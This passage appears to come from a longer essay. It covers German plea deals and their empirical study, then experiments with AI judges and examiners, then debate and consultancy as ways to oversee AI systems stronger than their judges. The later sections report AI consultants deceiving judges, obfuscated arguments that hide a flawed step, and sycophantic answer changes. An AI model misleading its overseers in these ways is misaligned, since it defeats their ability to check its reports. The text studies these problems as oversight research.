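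The court can withdraw its promise if it has overlooked something important or if new facts make the promised sentencing range inappropriate. It must warn the defendant of this before he agrees. If it withdraws, it cannot use his confession.

Several rules are meant to prevent secret deals. The presiding judge must disclose at the public hearing any earlier talks aimed at a deal and what the participants said. The trial record must contain the deal or state that there was none, and the written judgment must mention any deal. If there is a deal, the defendant cannot waive his right to appeal.

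Four defendants challenged their convictions before the Federal Constitutional Court, and three of them also challenged the statute. One of their representatives was Schünemann, whose experiments had shown how reading the file can influence a judge. On 19 March 2013 the court upheld the statute but banned all deals outside it. It also held that judges must test a negotiated confession against evidence heard at trial, not just against the file.

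This last requirement matters because many defendants confess by saying only that the charges are true. The prosecutor wrote those charges from the file, so such a confession will always match the file, and comparing the two will not reveal any mistakes in it.

### How many deals broke the rules

For the 2013 case, law professor Karsten Altenhain interviewed 190 criminal judges in North Rhine-Westphalia, along with 68 prosecutors and 76 defence lawyers. The judges estimated that deals had settled 17.9% of cases in local courts and 23% in regional courts, which try more serious cases. Slightly more than half of the judges thought over half of all deals might break the rules. Asked about their own conduct, 38.3% admitted they did not always check whether a negotiated confession was credible, and 46.7% said they left the deal out of the written judgment.

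The Federal Constitutional Court blamed the courts rather than the statute for these violations, but told parliament to keep monitoring the practice. A later and larger evaluation, *Die Praxis der Verständigung im Strafprozess* (Altenhain, Jahn and Kinzig 2020), combined an online survey of 1,567 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers across Germany with 609 telephone interviews, an analysis of court files and a review of appeal decisions. The table shows answers from the telephone interviews. An informal deal is one that breaks any legal requirement, including the duty to report earlier talks.

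| | Judges | Prosecutors | Defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of deals that were informal, local courts | 31.7% | 21.1% | 45.4% |
| Estimated share of deals that were informal, regional courts | 7.0% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Say the court always checks negotiated confessions | 78.6% | 47.0% | 20.0% |
| Have named an exact sentence, or known a court to do so | 14.0% | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| Have named one sentence with a confession and another without, or known a court to do so | 33.9% | 52.3% | 78.6% |

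Judges who checked a detailed confession mostly compared it with the case file, and 68.2% said they always did this. Only 34.7% said they always or often heard witnesses other than the investigating officer. Twelve judges admitted saying at the public hearing that no talks had taken place when they had.

### What the answers can show

Judges have little reason to falsely admit to breaking the law, so their answers are good evidence that informal deals continued after 2013. The answers probably understate how common the deals were. Some judges who denied making any informal deals also described handling deals in ways that broke the rules, apparently without realizing it.

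Altenhain and colleagues think that judges and prosecutors tended to give the answers expected of them, and that some defence lawyers may have exaggerated. But the groups' answers could also differ if everyone were honest. In the online survey, 29.4% of judges and 80.4% of defence lawyers said that informal deals had occurred in their own practice. If three in ten judges make such deals, a lawyer who negotiates with five judges chosen at random has an 83% chance of encountering at least one who does. It is therefore fairer to compare the groups' estimates of the share of deals that were informal, which differ less.

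The two surveys also cannot show whether the 2013 judgment improved matters. The share of judges who said they always checked confessions rose from 61.7% to 78.6%, but the first survey covered only one state, and by the second every judge had reason to know the correct answer. Court files could have provided a check on what people said, but the researchers obtained only 34 files with a completed deal. They got most of these by asking judges to volunteer case numbers, and judges who ignore the rules were presumably less likely to volunteer.

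### Two years or four

Suppose a bookkeeper is on trial for helping her employer defraud investors. She is innocent, but she signed the false invoices. The presiding judge tells her to expect two years in prison if she confesses and four if the court convicts her after a full trial.

If a defendant faces four years after a trial or two years if she confesses, and she thinks conviction is 60% likely, her expected sentence at trial is 2.4 years, so the offer is better. She should accept whenever she thinks conviction is more than 50% likely. With the more usual discount of a quarter, the offer would be three years, and she should accept only if she thinks conviction is more than 75% likely. A larger discount therefore means that weaker evidence is enough to make an innocent person confess.

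The type of sentence can matter even more than its length. German courts can suspend only prison sentences of up to two years. If the judge also promises to suspend the sentence, the bookkeeper can go home. If she considers a suspended sentence as bad as six months in prison, she should confess even if the chance of conviction is only 13%.

A guilty bookkeeper facing the same evidence would make the same calculation. A confession would therefore be weak evidence of guilt, unless innocent people are more reluctant to confess for other reasons, as many probably are.

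The judge's offer may also change the bookkeeper's estimate of her chances. An American prosecutor who predicts a conviction might be bluffing, but in Germany the prediction comes from a judge who has read the file and will still help decide the verdict if the bookkeeper refuses the deal.

One of the cases before the Federal Constitutional Court shows how strong this pressure can be. A Berlin court told two men accused of two aggravated robberies that a conviction after a contested trial would mean at least three years for each robbery. If they confessed, it could treat the robberies as less serious and suspend the sentences. They had an 85-minute break to decide, and the presiding judge urged them to be quick. One of them later said his lawyer had warned that he might be arrested in the courtroom if he refused. Both confessed by confirming the charges. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned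 the conviction of the man who reported the warning, partly because the gap between the two outcomes was too large, but it declined to say exactly how large a gap is lawful.

Gaps of half or more, as in the bookkeeper's case, seem to be unusual. Among people who had named two sentences or heard a court do so, 3% of judges and 13% of defence lawyers put the average gap that high. The most common estimate was a quarter among judges and a third among defence lawyers. Even so, 87% of the judges who described the effects had seen a defendant confess after denying the crime.

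Altenhain and colleagues also asked the 110 defence lawyers with such experience whether a client had then made a confession that they were not convinced of for legal or factual reasons. About 82% said yes, or 64% of all 140 lawyers interviewed. The researchers call these confessions false, but a lawyer's doubts do not prove that the client was innocent. Some lawyers may have doubted only whether the conduct was a crime, or whether it was as serious as charged.

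### What a defence lawyer can trade

Because the German judge has to investigate the case, a defence lawyer can offer to spare her work or threaten to create more. The lawyer can ask for more witnesses and experts to be heard, and the court may refuse only for reasons listed in the code. In a tax fraud case with foreign companies and thousands of invoices, a well-prepared lawyer might add months to the trial with such requests. An inexperienced lawyer may not know which requests the court has to grant, and a poorly paid one may not have time to write them.

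The parties have less to trade in simple cases. According to official figures for 2018, trials took an average of 1.2 hearing days in local courts and 5.0 in regional courts sitting at first instance. A confession to shoplifting may save the judge an hour. By contrast, Haasis (2022) cites an earlier survey in which 95.5% of respondents had taken part in talks about a deal in economic crime cases.

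The evaluation's court files fit this account. The defence proposed 27 of the 34 deals. The court or the prosecutor proposed the other seven, all in cases with a lot of material, such as tax offences or extensive fraud. About a sixth of the judges interviewed admitted proposing a sentence they considered too lenient. Those who had agreed to such sentences said they wanted to avoid hearing more evidence and to finish sooner.

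But trial length does not fully explain why courts make deals. In the telephone interviews, judges estimated that deals end 12.2% of cases in local courts and 13.2% in regional courts. Local judges have so many cases that saving even a little time on each may be worthwhile. They face the same time pressure as American disability judges, but can relieve it by bargaining.

Defendants without a lawyer often cannot bargain. About half of the local court judges said they made no deals with unrepresented defendants, and in all 34 files the defendant had a lawyer. Judges may refuse in order to protect people who do not understand what they are giving up, but the refusal also denies those defendants the lighter sentence a deal would bring.

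Having a lawyer does not guarantee a good bargain. Nearly two-fifths of the defence lawyers said they had accepted a sentence they considered too high. Defendants usually do not attend talks held outside the trial, so they depend on their lawyer's account of what the judge offered. A lawyer who appears regularly before the same judge, or who earns little from a long trial, may also have personal reasons to settle.

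Bargaining therefore restores some of the unequal advocacy that judge-led investigation is meant to reduce. The extent is unknown because neither survey compared the sentence reductions that stronger and weaker lawyers obtained for similar clients.

### Workload, consent and the American comparison

Supporters of the practice can reply that courts could not try every case in full with their present staff. During long trials, witnesses forget and defendants may wait in custody. A confession can also spare the victim of a sexual offence from testifying. Italy, too, relies on shortened procedures to make its criminal courts workable. Staff at the Federal Court of Justice and the federal prosecutor's office thought hiring more people would do most to reduce informal deals. Only one of the 38 who answered wanted to ban negotiated judgments altogether.

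The argument from consent is harder to dismiss, because if the innocent bookkeeper really has a 60% chance of conviction, banning the deal would leave her worse off. Her underlying problem is that the trial is likely to reach the wrong verdict. But the argument depends on four years being the sentence she would have received if nobody had bargained. If the judge would otherwise have given her three, the extra year is a penalty for refusing the deal. Consent also cannot justify skipping the investigation, because the public has an interest in whether the right person goes to prison.

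In the United States, the prosecutor usually makes the offer and can bargain over the charges as well as the sentence. Federal judges may not take part in the talks. A guilty plea replaces the trial, and the judge needs only some factual basis to accept it. The much higher American rate of plea bargaining suggests that the German duty to investigate still has some effect, although German courts also have other ways to avoid a trial, such as dismissing a minor case in return for a payment.

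American law also allows much larger gaps between the sentence offered in a deal and the sentence after trial. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years for passing a forged check worth $88.30 and threatened to seek a mandatory life sentence if he refused. Hayes refused and received life, and the US Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. A German judge who offered the same choice would almost certainly violate the 2013 judgment, but a higher court could correct this only if someone appealed. The Federal Constitutional Court expected prosecutors to challenge unlawful deals, even ones they had agreed to. Prosecutors had brought ten of the 199 appeals in deal cases that Altenhain and colleagues examined.

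## Experiments with AI judges and AI examiners

German judges bargain over confessions, and American disability judges accept files with little evidence, partly because they are short of time. An AI model can read a long file in minutes and question one party without keeping the next one waiting, so it might remove a major practical limit on judge-led investigation. Whether it would also make the advocates matter less depends on its role. An AI judge reads both sides' arguments and decides, while an AI examiner asks questions and gathers facts itself, on behalf of neither side.

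An AI judge has no client and no stake in the result, but it still learns about the case from the parties. If one side has a much better advocate, the judge reads a much better argument for that side, as a human judge would. An AI examiner could depend less on the advocates if it can choose the right questions.

### Four advocates and twenty AI judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argues the case. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A dissent shows that competent lawyers disagreed, so a good argument could plausibly win the case for either side.

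Four AI models of differing ability acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For each trial, a program picked a case at random and drew one argument for each side, always from different advocates. The AI judge read the facts, the legal question and both arguments, and named a winner. The 20 judge configurations included large and small models, and versions of the same model with more or less reasoning. Each decided the same 1,200 trials, making 24,000 decisions in all.

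Because chance decided which side an advocate argued, a judge who ignored the arguments would find for each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that half. If two advocates win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

|*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 90 of 100 trials and the other wins 10, persuadability is (90 − 10)/200, or 0.40. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the same advocate always wins.

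All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest (usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o), it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Luck inflates these figures slightly. With 100 trials per pair, the more successful advocate would win about 54% of the time on average even if the judge ignored the arguments, so the effect is modest for judges near 58%.

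The merits of the cases cannot explain these gaps, because every advocate argued both sides of the same cases. Some persuadability is desirable, though, because a judge whom no argument could move would not give the parties a real hearing, and an advocate may win by raising a legal point that the judge ought to consider. Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how much persuadability is right.

The results could overstate the effect in an ordinary court, because the cases were unusually close and a better argument should matter less when the law is clear. They could also understate it, because both sides had the same agreed facts. The advocates could not find evidence or question witnesses, and those tasks would give a stronger advocate more ways to win.

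### Sound judgment or guesswork

A judge may have a low persuadability score because it keeps to its own view of the case, or because it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and decides almost at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to find out which. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they recorded the judge's answer from the facts alone, then gave it the facts again with a single argument for the opposite side.

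| AI judge | Average persuadability | Decisions that changed when the order changed | Answers that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 0.12 | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

(The two further tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro.)

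GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability in the table, but its decision changed with the order more often than chance would predict. Its low score therefore reflects inconsistent judgment. Gemini 3 Pro had a low score and was fairly steady, which suggests that it assessed the cases independently. DeepSeek-chat was about as steady as GPT-5.1 when the order changed, but it followed the better advocate far more often. A court that looked only for low persuadability might choose GPT-5-nano, which is probably the worst judge of the six.

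Even Gemini's decision depended on the order in one trial out of nine. A court could have its AI judge decide every case in both orders and send a case to a human if the two decisions differ.

In another version of the one-sided test, the judge saw its own earlier answer, as it would in a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its answer in 55% of cases instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. Having two opposing advocates largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. An AI examiner that questions the parties separately would lose this protection, which is a reason to let each party respond to what the other has told the examiner.

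### Giving the weaker advocate better arguments

In half of the trials, the advocates also read a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. If GPT-4o lost only because it missed the best points, the summary should have closed most of the gap. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the changes was statistically significant. With DeepSeek-chat as the judge, the strongest advocate still beat the weakest about nine times out of ten.

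Suttle and Lillis then had the same model argue both sides, with the summary given to only one. The side with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates with four judges, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32, and GPT-4o gained more from it than GPT-5.1 did. Missing legal points therefore explain some of a weak advocate's disadvantage, but apparently not most of it. If the same is true of human advocates, a judge who tells the weaker party what its case is missing, as German judges must, will only partly make up for a poor lawyer.

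Nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than these models. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) explains that finding out would require experiments on judges. Senior judges' time is expensive, and most studies that compare AI models with people have used paid survey participants instead. The Philadelphia murder cases do not offer a comparison, because the lawyers in them also investigated and negotiated.

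### Sympathy and unstable answers

Posner and Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on another irrelevant influence, sympathy for the defendant. According to Suttle, they concluded that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and that sympathy influenced it less than it influenced the human judges. This could be an advantage, since irrelevant details about the victim and suspect nearly doubled the conviction rate among the Dutch judges Rassin studied. But a judge that ignores sympathy may still favor the side with the better advocate.

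AI judges can also give inconsistent answers. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 hard questions about who should win a legal dispute, each based on a real case and including the facts and both sides' arguments. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sometimes found for a different party when given exactly the same question again, even at temperature 0, a setting that removes as much randomness as possible.

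Repetition can reduce this problem. If a model finds for the plaintiff 70% of the time, a majority vote of 11 runs will find for the plaintiff about 92% of the time. But the vote only makes the court reach the model's usual answer more often, even when that answer is wrong.

### Knowing what to ask

An AI examiner must first notice that a fact is missing. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested how much people without legal training leave out. Eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real civil cases, spending two minutes on each, then described them from memory as if asking for legal advice. The law students included 87% of the facts that legal experts considered crucial, while the others included 68% in descriptions that were almost as long. People probably remember their own disputes better, but they may have just as little idea which facts matter.

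AI models often failed to ask about the gaps. When three models received the incomplete descriptions without special instructions, only 4% to 7% of their answers said the information was insufficient. Between 34% and 41% simply predicted the result.

For the main experiment, the researchers used 432 Chinese civil judgments covering 36 kinds of dispute. For each case, they wrote two conversations between a plaintiff and a legal adviser, one complete and one without the crucial facts. They told ten AI models to ask a question if something important was missing and otherwise to predict the verdict. Another AI model played the plaintiff and answered their questions from the real facts.

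The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 for telling complete conversations from incomplete ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It recognized 84% of the incomplete conversations but only 61% of the complete ones, so it asked unnecessary questions more often than it decided too early. That is the safer mistake, though it takes more of the parties' time. When told that something was missing, the model asked at least one relevant and answerable question within two attempts in 74% of cases.

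The next table shows how questioning affected the predictions of three leading models. The scores measure agreement with the real verdicts, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete facts, no questions | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| After up to three questions of the model's choice | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
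| After questions that missed the crucial facts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| After questions that recovered the crucial facts | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Complete facts from the start | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Claude Opus 5's questions recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost through the missing facts. Across all ten models, predictions after questioning were on average 24% less accurate than predictions from complete facts. Questions that missed the crucial facts made predictions worse than no questions at all, perhaps because the extra material distracted the model. An active examiner who pursues the wrong subject may therefore do more harm than a passive judge. (The researchers deliberately constructed the successful and unsuccessful questioning, so these rows do not show how often either would happen.)

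The models were worst at asking useful questions about amounts of money, where the relevant facts are often spread over several payments. They did better on questions of ownership or fault. Suppose a tenant says that her landlord kept too much of her deposit. An examiner would probably ask who caused the damage, but it might not ask whether the tenant had already paid for some of the repairs.

The simulated plaintiffs were also unusually cooperative. When the plaintiff first gave incomplete or mistaken information and corrected it in the next reply, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.52 to 0.45. Real litigants may never correct a false answer, especially if the truth would hurt them.

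LexPilot tests only part of an examiner's job. The models questioned one side and could not check the answers with the opponent, call a witness or order a document. In the experiment by Block and Parker, the hard part was uncovering a fact that one party wanted to hide. In LexPilot, the plaintiff knows the fact and will reveal it when asked. If models miss a fifth or a quarter of such facts even in this easier setting, they are not yet a reliable replacement for a lawyer who knows what to bring up, though they could already help someone who has no lawyer.

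### AI models presiding over simulated trials

In some simulations, an AI judge also questions the parties. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimCourt, a simulated Chinese criminal court in which AI models play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and court reporter. Before the trial, the judge model looks up the law and similar cases and plans what it needs to clarify. The prosecutor and defence lawyer question the defendant, and the judge may add its own questions.

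An evaluation of SimCourt compared its sentences in 200 real cases with those the courts had imposed. It also tested a version with no simulated trial.

| | With a simulated trial | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence in the correct legal range | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Correct on whether to grant probation | 73.0% | 50.5% |
| Correct on whether to impose a fine | 83.5% | 68.0% |

The trial helped most with probation, which may depend on personal circumstances that emerge in the hearing. But removing the trial took away both the judge's questions and the lawyers' arguments, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

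Three legal experts also compared transcripts of 20 real trials with simulations of the same cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the simulated judge overall in 95% of cases, but in only 55% for keeping cross-examination within the law, its weakest area. In one real trial, the judge had the bailiff show the defendant his signed statement to verify, and later formally ruled that the evidence was valid. The simulated judge only asked whether he had signed voluntarily, and closed the evidence stage without a ruling. A clear, well-organized transcript may impress experts even if the judge has overlooked something that would matter in a real dispute.

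Results from a wider range of tasks were less impressive. In *Ready Jurist One*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2025) had 17 models give legal advice, draft documents and preside over civil and criminal trials. None scored above 60% overall. GPT-4o completed 87% of the required steps in civil trials, but its judgments scored only 28.5 out of 100. These models are now well out of date, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

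AI judges came closer to real courts in a newer simulation, *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which follows a civil dispute from the first consultation to the appeal. Their verdicts scored 7.98 out of 10 for agreement with the real ones. Their lowest score was 7.02, for citing the exact legal provision.

All these simulations take their facts from real court records, so somebody had already found the witnesses, collected the documents and worked out which facts mattered. Agreement with the real verdict also counts as success, even if the real court was wrong. A simulated Outreau trial built from Burgaud's file would start with the same misleading accusations, and these experiments don't show whether an AI judge would have noticed how the accusers came to agree.

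### The same examiner in every case

AI is already used in real disputes as well as simulations. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitration service in 2026. Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying the idea was "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the result. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that an AI model appeared to have largely drafted.

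Human review is a sensible precaution, but the reviewer starts from a finished decision and may just confirm it, as most of the judges who reviewed Burgaud's work did. Review would be a stronger check if the reviewer also had to read the parties' original submissions, preferably before seeing the AI's decision.

Using one model for many cases also makes the same mistakes likely to recur, and another copy of the model would probably miss them too. Human judges have different blind spots, so one judge may catch what another missed.

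Suppose that human examiners get 10% of 10,000 cases wrong and an AI examiner gets only 5% wrong. Before any review, the humans make 1,000 mistakes and the AI makes 500. Now suppose that a second examiner reviews every case. If human reviewers independently miss 10% of the mistakes, 100 will remain. If the same AI model reviews its own cases and repeats its reasoning, all 500 will remain. A human who independently reviewed the AI's decisions and also missed 10% of the mistakes would leave only 50. (The numbers are invented, and real human reviewers are less independent than this, as Outreau showed.)

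The AI's 500 mistakes might also affect the same kind of person. If the model tends to rate tenants who paid their rent in cash as less credible, for example, it will do so in every eviction case, and they will have no chance of getting a different examiner.

Using models from different developers might reduce the problem, but they may share some blind spots too. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare pairs of the advocates' arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges, which came from six developers, also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The AI judges may all have been responding to something the graduates considered unimportant. This is weak evidence, however, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

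A shared examiner would also make it easier for parties to tailor their arguments to the decision-maker. In the same experiment, some judges based on the Qwen models significantly favored the advocate who made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the one who made fewer. An insurer with thousands of cases could test different arguments on the court's model until it found what worked. This would give what Galanter calls a repeat player a new advantage, since a person with one case would have less reason and less money to do the same. A court could respond by changing models without notice, but this would make its decisions somewhat less consistent.

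Consistency is one of the main attractions of a shared AI examiner. A single model should narrow the wide gap in award rates between lenient and strict disability judges in America. Its mistakes are also easier to study. Researchers can run it on thousands of old cases, change one detail at a time and correct a bias everywhere at once, which they cannot do with 1,500 human judges. But the same control could be used to introduce a bias, so a government that is often a party to the cases should not have sole control of the examiner's instructions.

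### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI examiner directly with argument between the parties on the same cases. SimCourt removed the questions and the arguments together. LexPilot compared questions with no questions, but had no opposing party. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, kept a debate between two AI advocates and added an AI judge to assess it. They found that this made answers about contracts more accurate in all three setups they tried.

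A direct test could use cases in which the researchers know all the facts and give each party only some of them. AI judges would read arguments from advocates of unequal skill, while AI examiners using the same model would question both parties and ask for documents. The researchers would swap the advocates between the parties to measure how much advocacy sways the decisions, and compare the decisions with the known facts to measure accuracy.

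Even a good result would not explain why anyone should trust the examiner to look for the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) argues that a neutral AI magistrate would have to be trained to seek the truth, which is the problem that debate between AI systems is meant to solve.

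## Debate between AI systems compared with questioning one system

An AI examiner would be most useful where it knows more than the people relying on it, but in those cases they could not tell whether it was honest. Suppose an AI model reads ten thousand pages of company records and concludes that the firm hid its losses. An auditor with time for fifty pages cannot check this directly, and if the model argues well, she may believe it even if it is wrong. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task.

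The problem also affects training, because developers often reward a model for answers that a person or another model approves of. If that judge cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give answers that only sound right.

Debate and consultancy both resemble a courtroom, with AI models arguing before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so that telling the truth is a debater's best way to win. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the model.

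### A judge questioning a partisan

In consultancy, the judge asks the questions, as in an inquisitorial procedure, but the consultant is an advocate without an opponent, assigned to persuade the judge of one answer. The closest legal parallel is a Social Security hearing where the claimant has a lawyer. The judge in that hearing can order other evidence, however, while the judge in a consultancy can only question the consultant.

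A finding that debate beats consultancy would show that two equal advocates are better than one, but not that they are better than an examiner who seeks the truth.

### The argument against a neutral AI magistrate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) raises an objection to using a neutral AI magistrate when the judge cannot check the answer herself and has to depend on an AI system. The magistrate would help her only if it really sought the truth. To train it to do so, developers would have to reward it for being truthful, which requires someone who can recognize the truth. The judge lacks this ability, so the proposal assumes that the problem is already solved.

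Each debater only needs to aim to win the judge's decision, not to establish the truth. Dewatripont and Tirole reached a similar conclusion about human investigators whose effort nobody can observe.

In a human court, adversarial debate brings the problem of unequal advocacy. Michael and colleagues reply that the same AI model can argue both sides, which removes differences in skill and in access to information. Long debates also cost much less with machines than with lawyers. Michael and colleagues leave open whether two slanted accounts will reliably lead a judge to the truth.

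The point about motivation is serious, but it partly applies to debate too. If the judge is also an AI model, developers have to train it to recognize the better case. Michael and colleagues suggest using questions with known answers and the decisions of skilled human judges. If that produces a reliable judge, similar training might produce a reliable examiner. Debate still has the advantage that a debater has a reason to point out the other side's mistakes, while nobody has the job of contradicting an examiner.

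### Equal skill, narrow examiners and shared blind spots

Two equally skilled debaters may still have unequally difficult tasks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. The debater on the wrong side presents a long chain of reasoning that contains a flaw. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but cannot say which step is wrong. If one of 200 steps is flawed and the judge has time to check only one, an opponent who guesses will expose the flaw one time in 200.

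The truth can also be easier to argue for. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that every debater tested was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. But developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

An AI examiner that only decides which documents to request and which questions to ask might be easier to check than an advocate who can use any argument. People can read its list of questions, and developers can test it on old cases in which they know the important facts. It could still mislead a court by leaving out a question, and success on old cases is little evidence of how it would perform on problems too hard for any human to judge. Michael and colleagues worry mainly about such problems. Most court cases are not that hard, so their argument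 is weaker against an AI examiner in an ordinary eviction case than against one supervising an AI system far more capable than people.

Two copies of one model also share its blind spots, as copies of an AI examiner would. If the model wrongly believes that a court has overruled a precedent, neither copy will rely on that precedent, even the copy whose case it would support. Using two different models could help, but one might be the better advocate, which would bring back the inequality that copying removed.

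### Experiments up to 2024

In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. When two opposing agents competed to convince it, its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Michael and colleagues used human experts as stand-ins for future AI systems. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued over a difficult question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

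Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters, but they quoted selectively. Those who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy decisions, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Questioning alone gave judges little protection against a skilled partisan. In debates, the most common source of error was an honest debater overlooking useful evidence. This contributed to 46% of the mistakes, some of which a better advocate for the truth might have prevented.

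When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy, partly because GPT-4's false claims were unconvincing and it seldom found good quotations. Judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models made judges less accurate when a single consultant argued for one side, but more accurate when two debaters argued for opposing sides.

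Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped most judges, but these judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. A judge who can examine the evidence directly may therefore not need advocates.

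They also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. This role is closer to that of a court-appointed expert, though the consultant still tries to persuade. The judge was about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching form of debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

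### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction stories had no reason to favor either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant and had access to relevant sources.

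Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs were right 71% of the time after debate and 56% after consultancy. Skeptics were right 69% and 64% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The consultant did the most harm when it contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, because about half of these judges changed their minds.

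A judge may also trust the AI system too much. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who questioned one unreliable model did much better than either the model or the people alone, which seemed to show that questioning a single system could work. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Participants could have achieved much of the gain without skilled cross-examination, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

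Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people difficult questions and told them that the model was right most of the time, but not always. The model's accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Opposing arguments may therefore be most useful as protection against a trusted source's occasional mistakes, which average accuracy can hide.

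The largest recent experiment with human judges is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It involved 507 people and covered obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

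| Experiment with human judges | Debaters and consultants | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

The two debaters were equally matched in all four comparisons, so the results do not show how debate performs when one side argues better, the situation in which Suttle and Lillis found AI judges persuadable.

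### Weaker AI judges

AI judges benefited less consistently. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did, and more correct answers to be argued out of.

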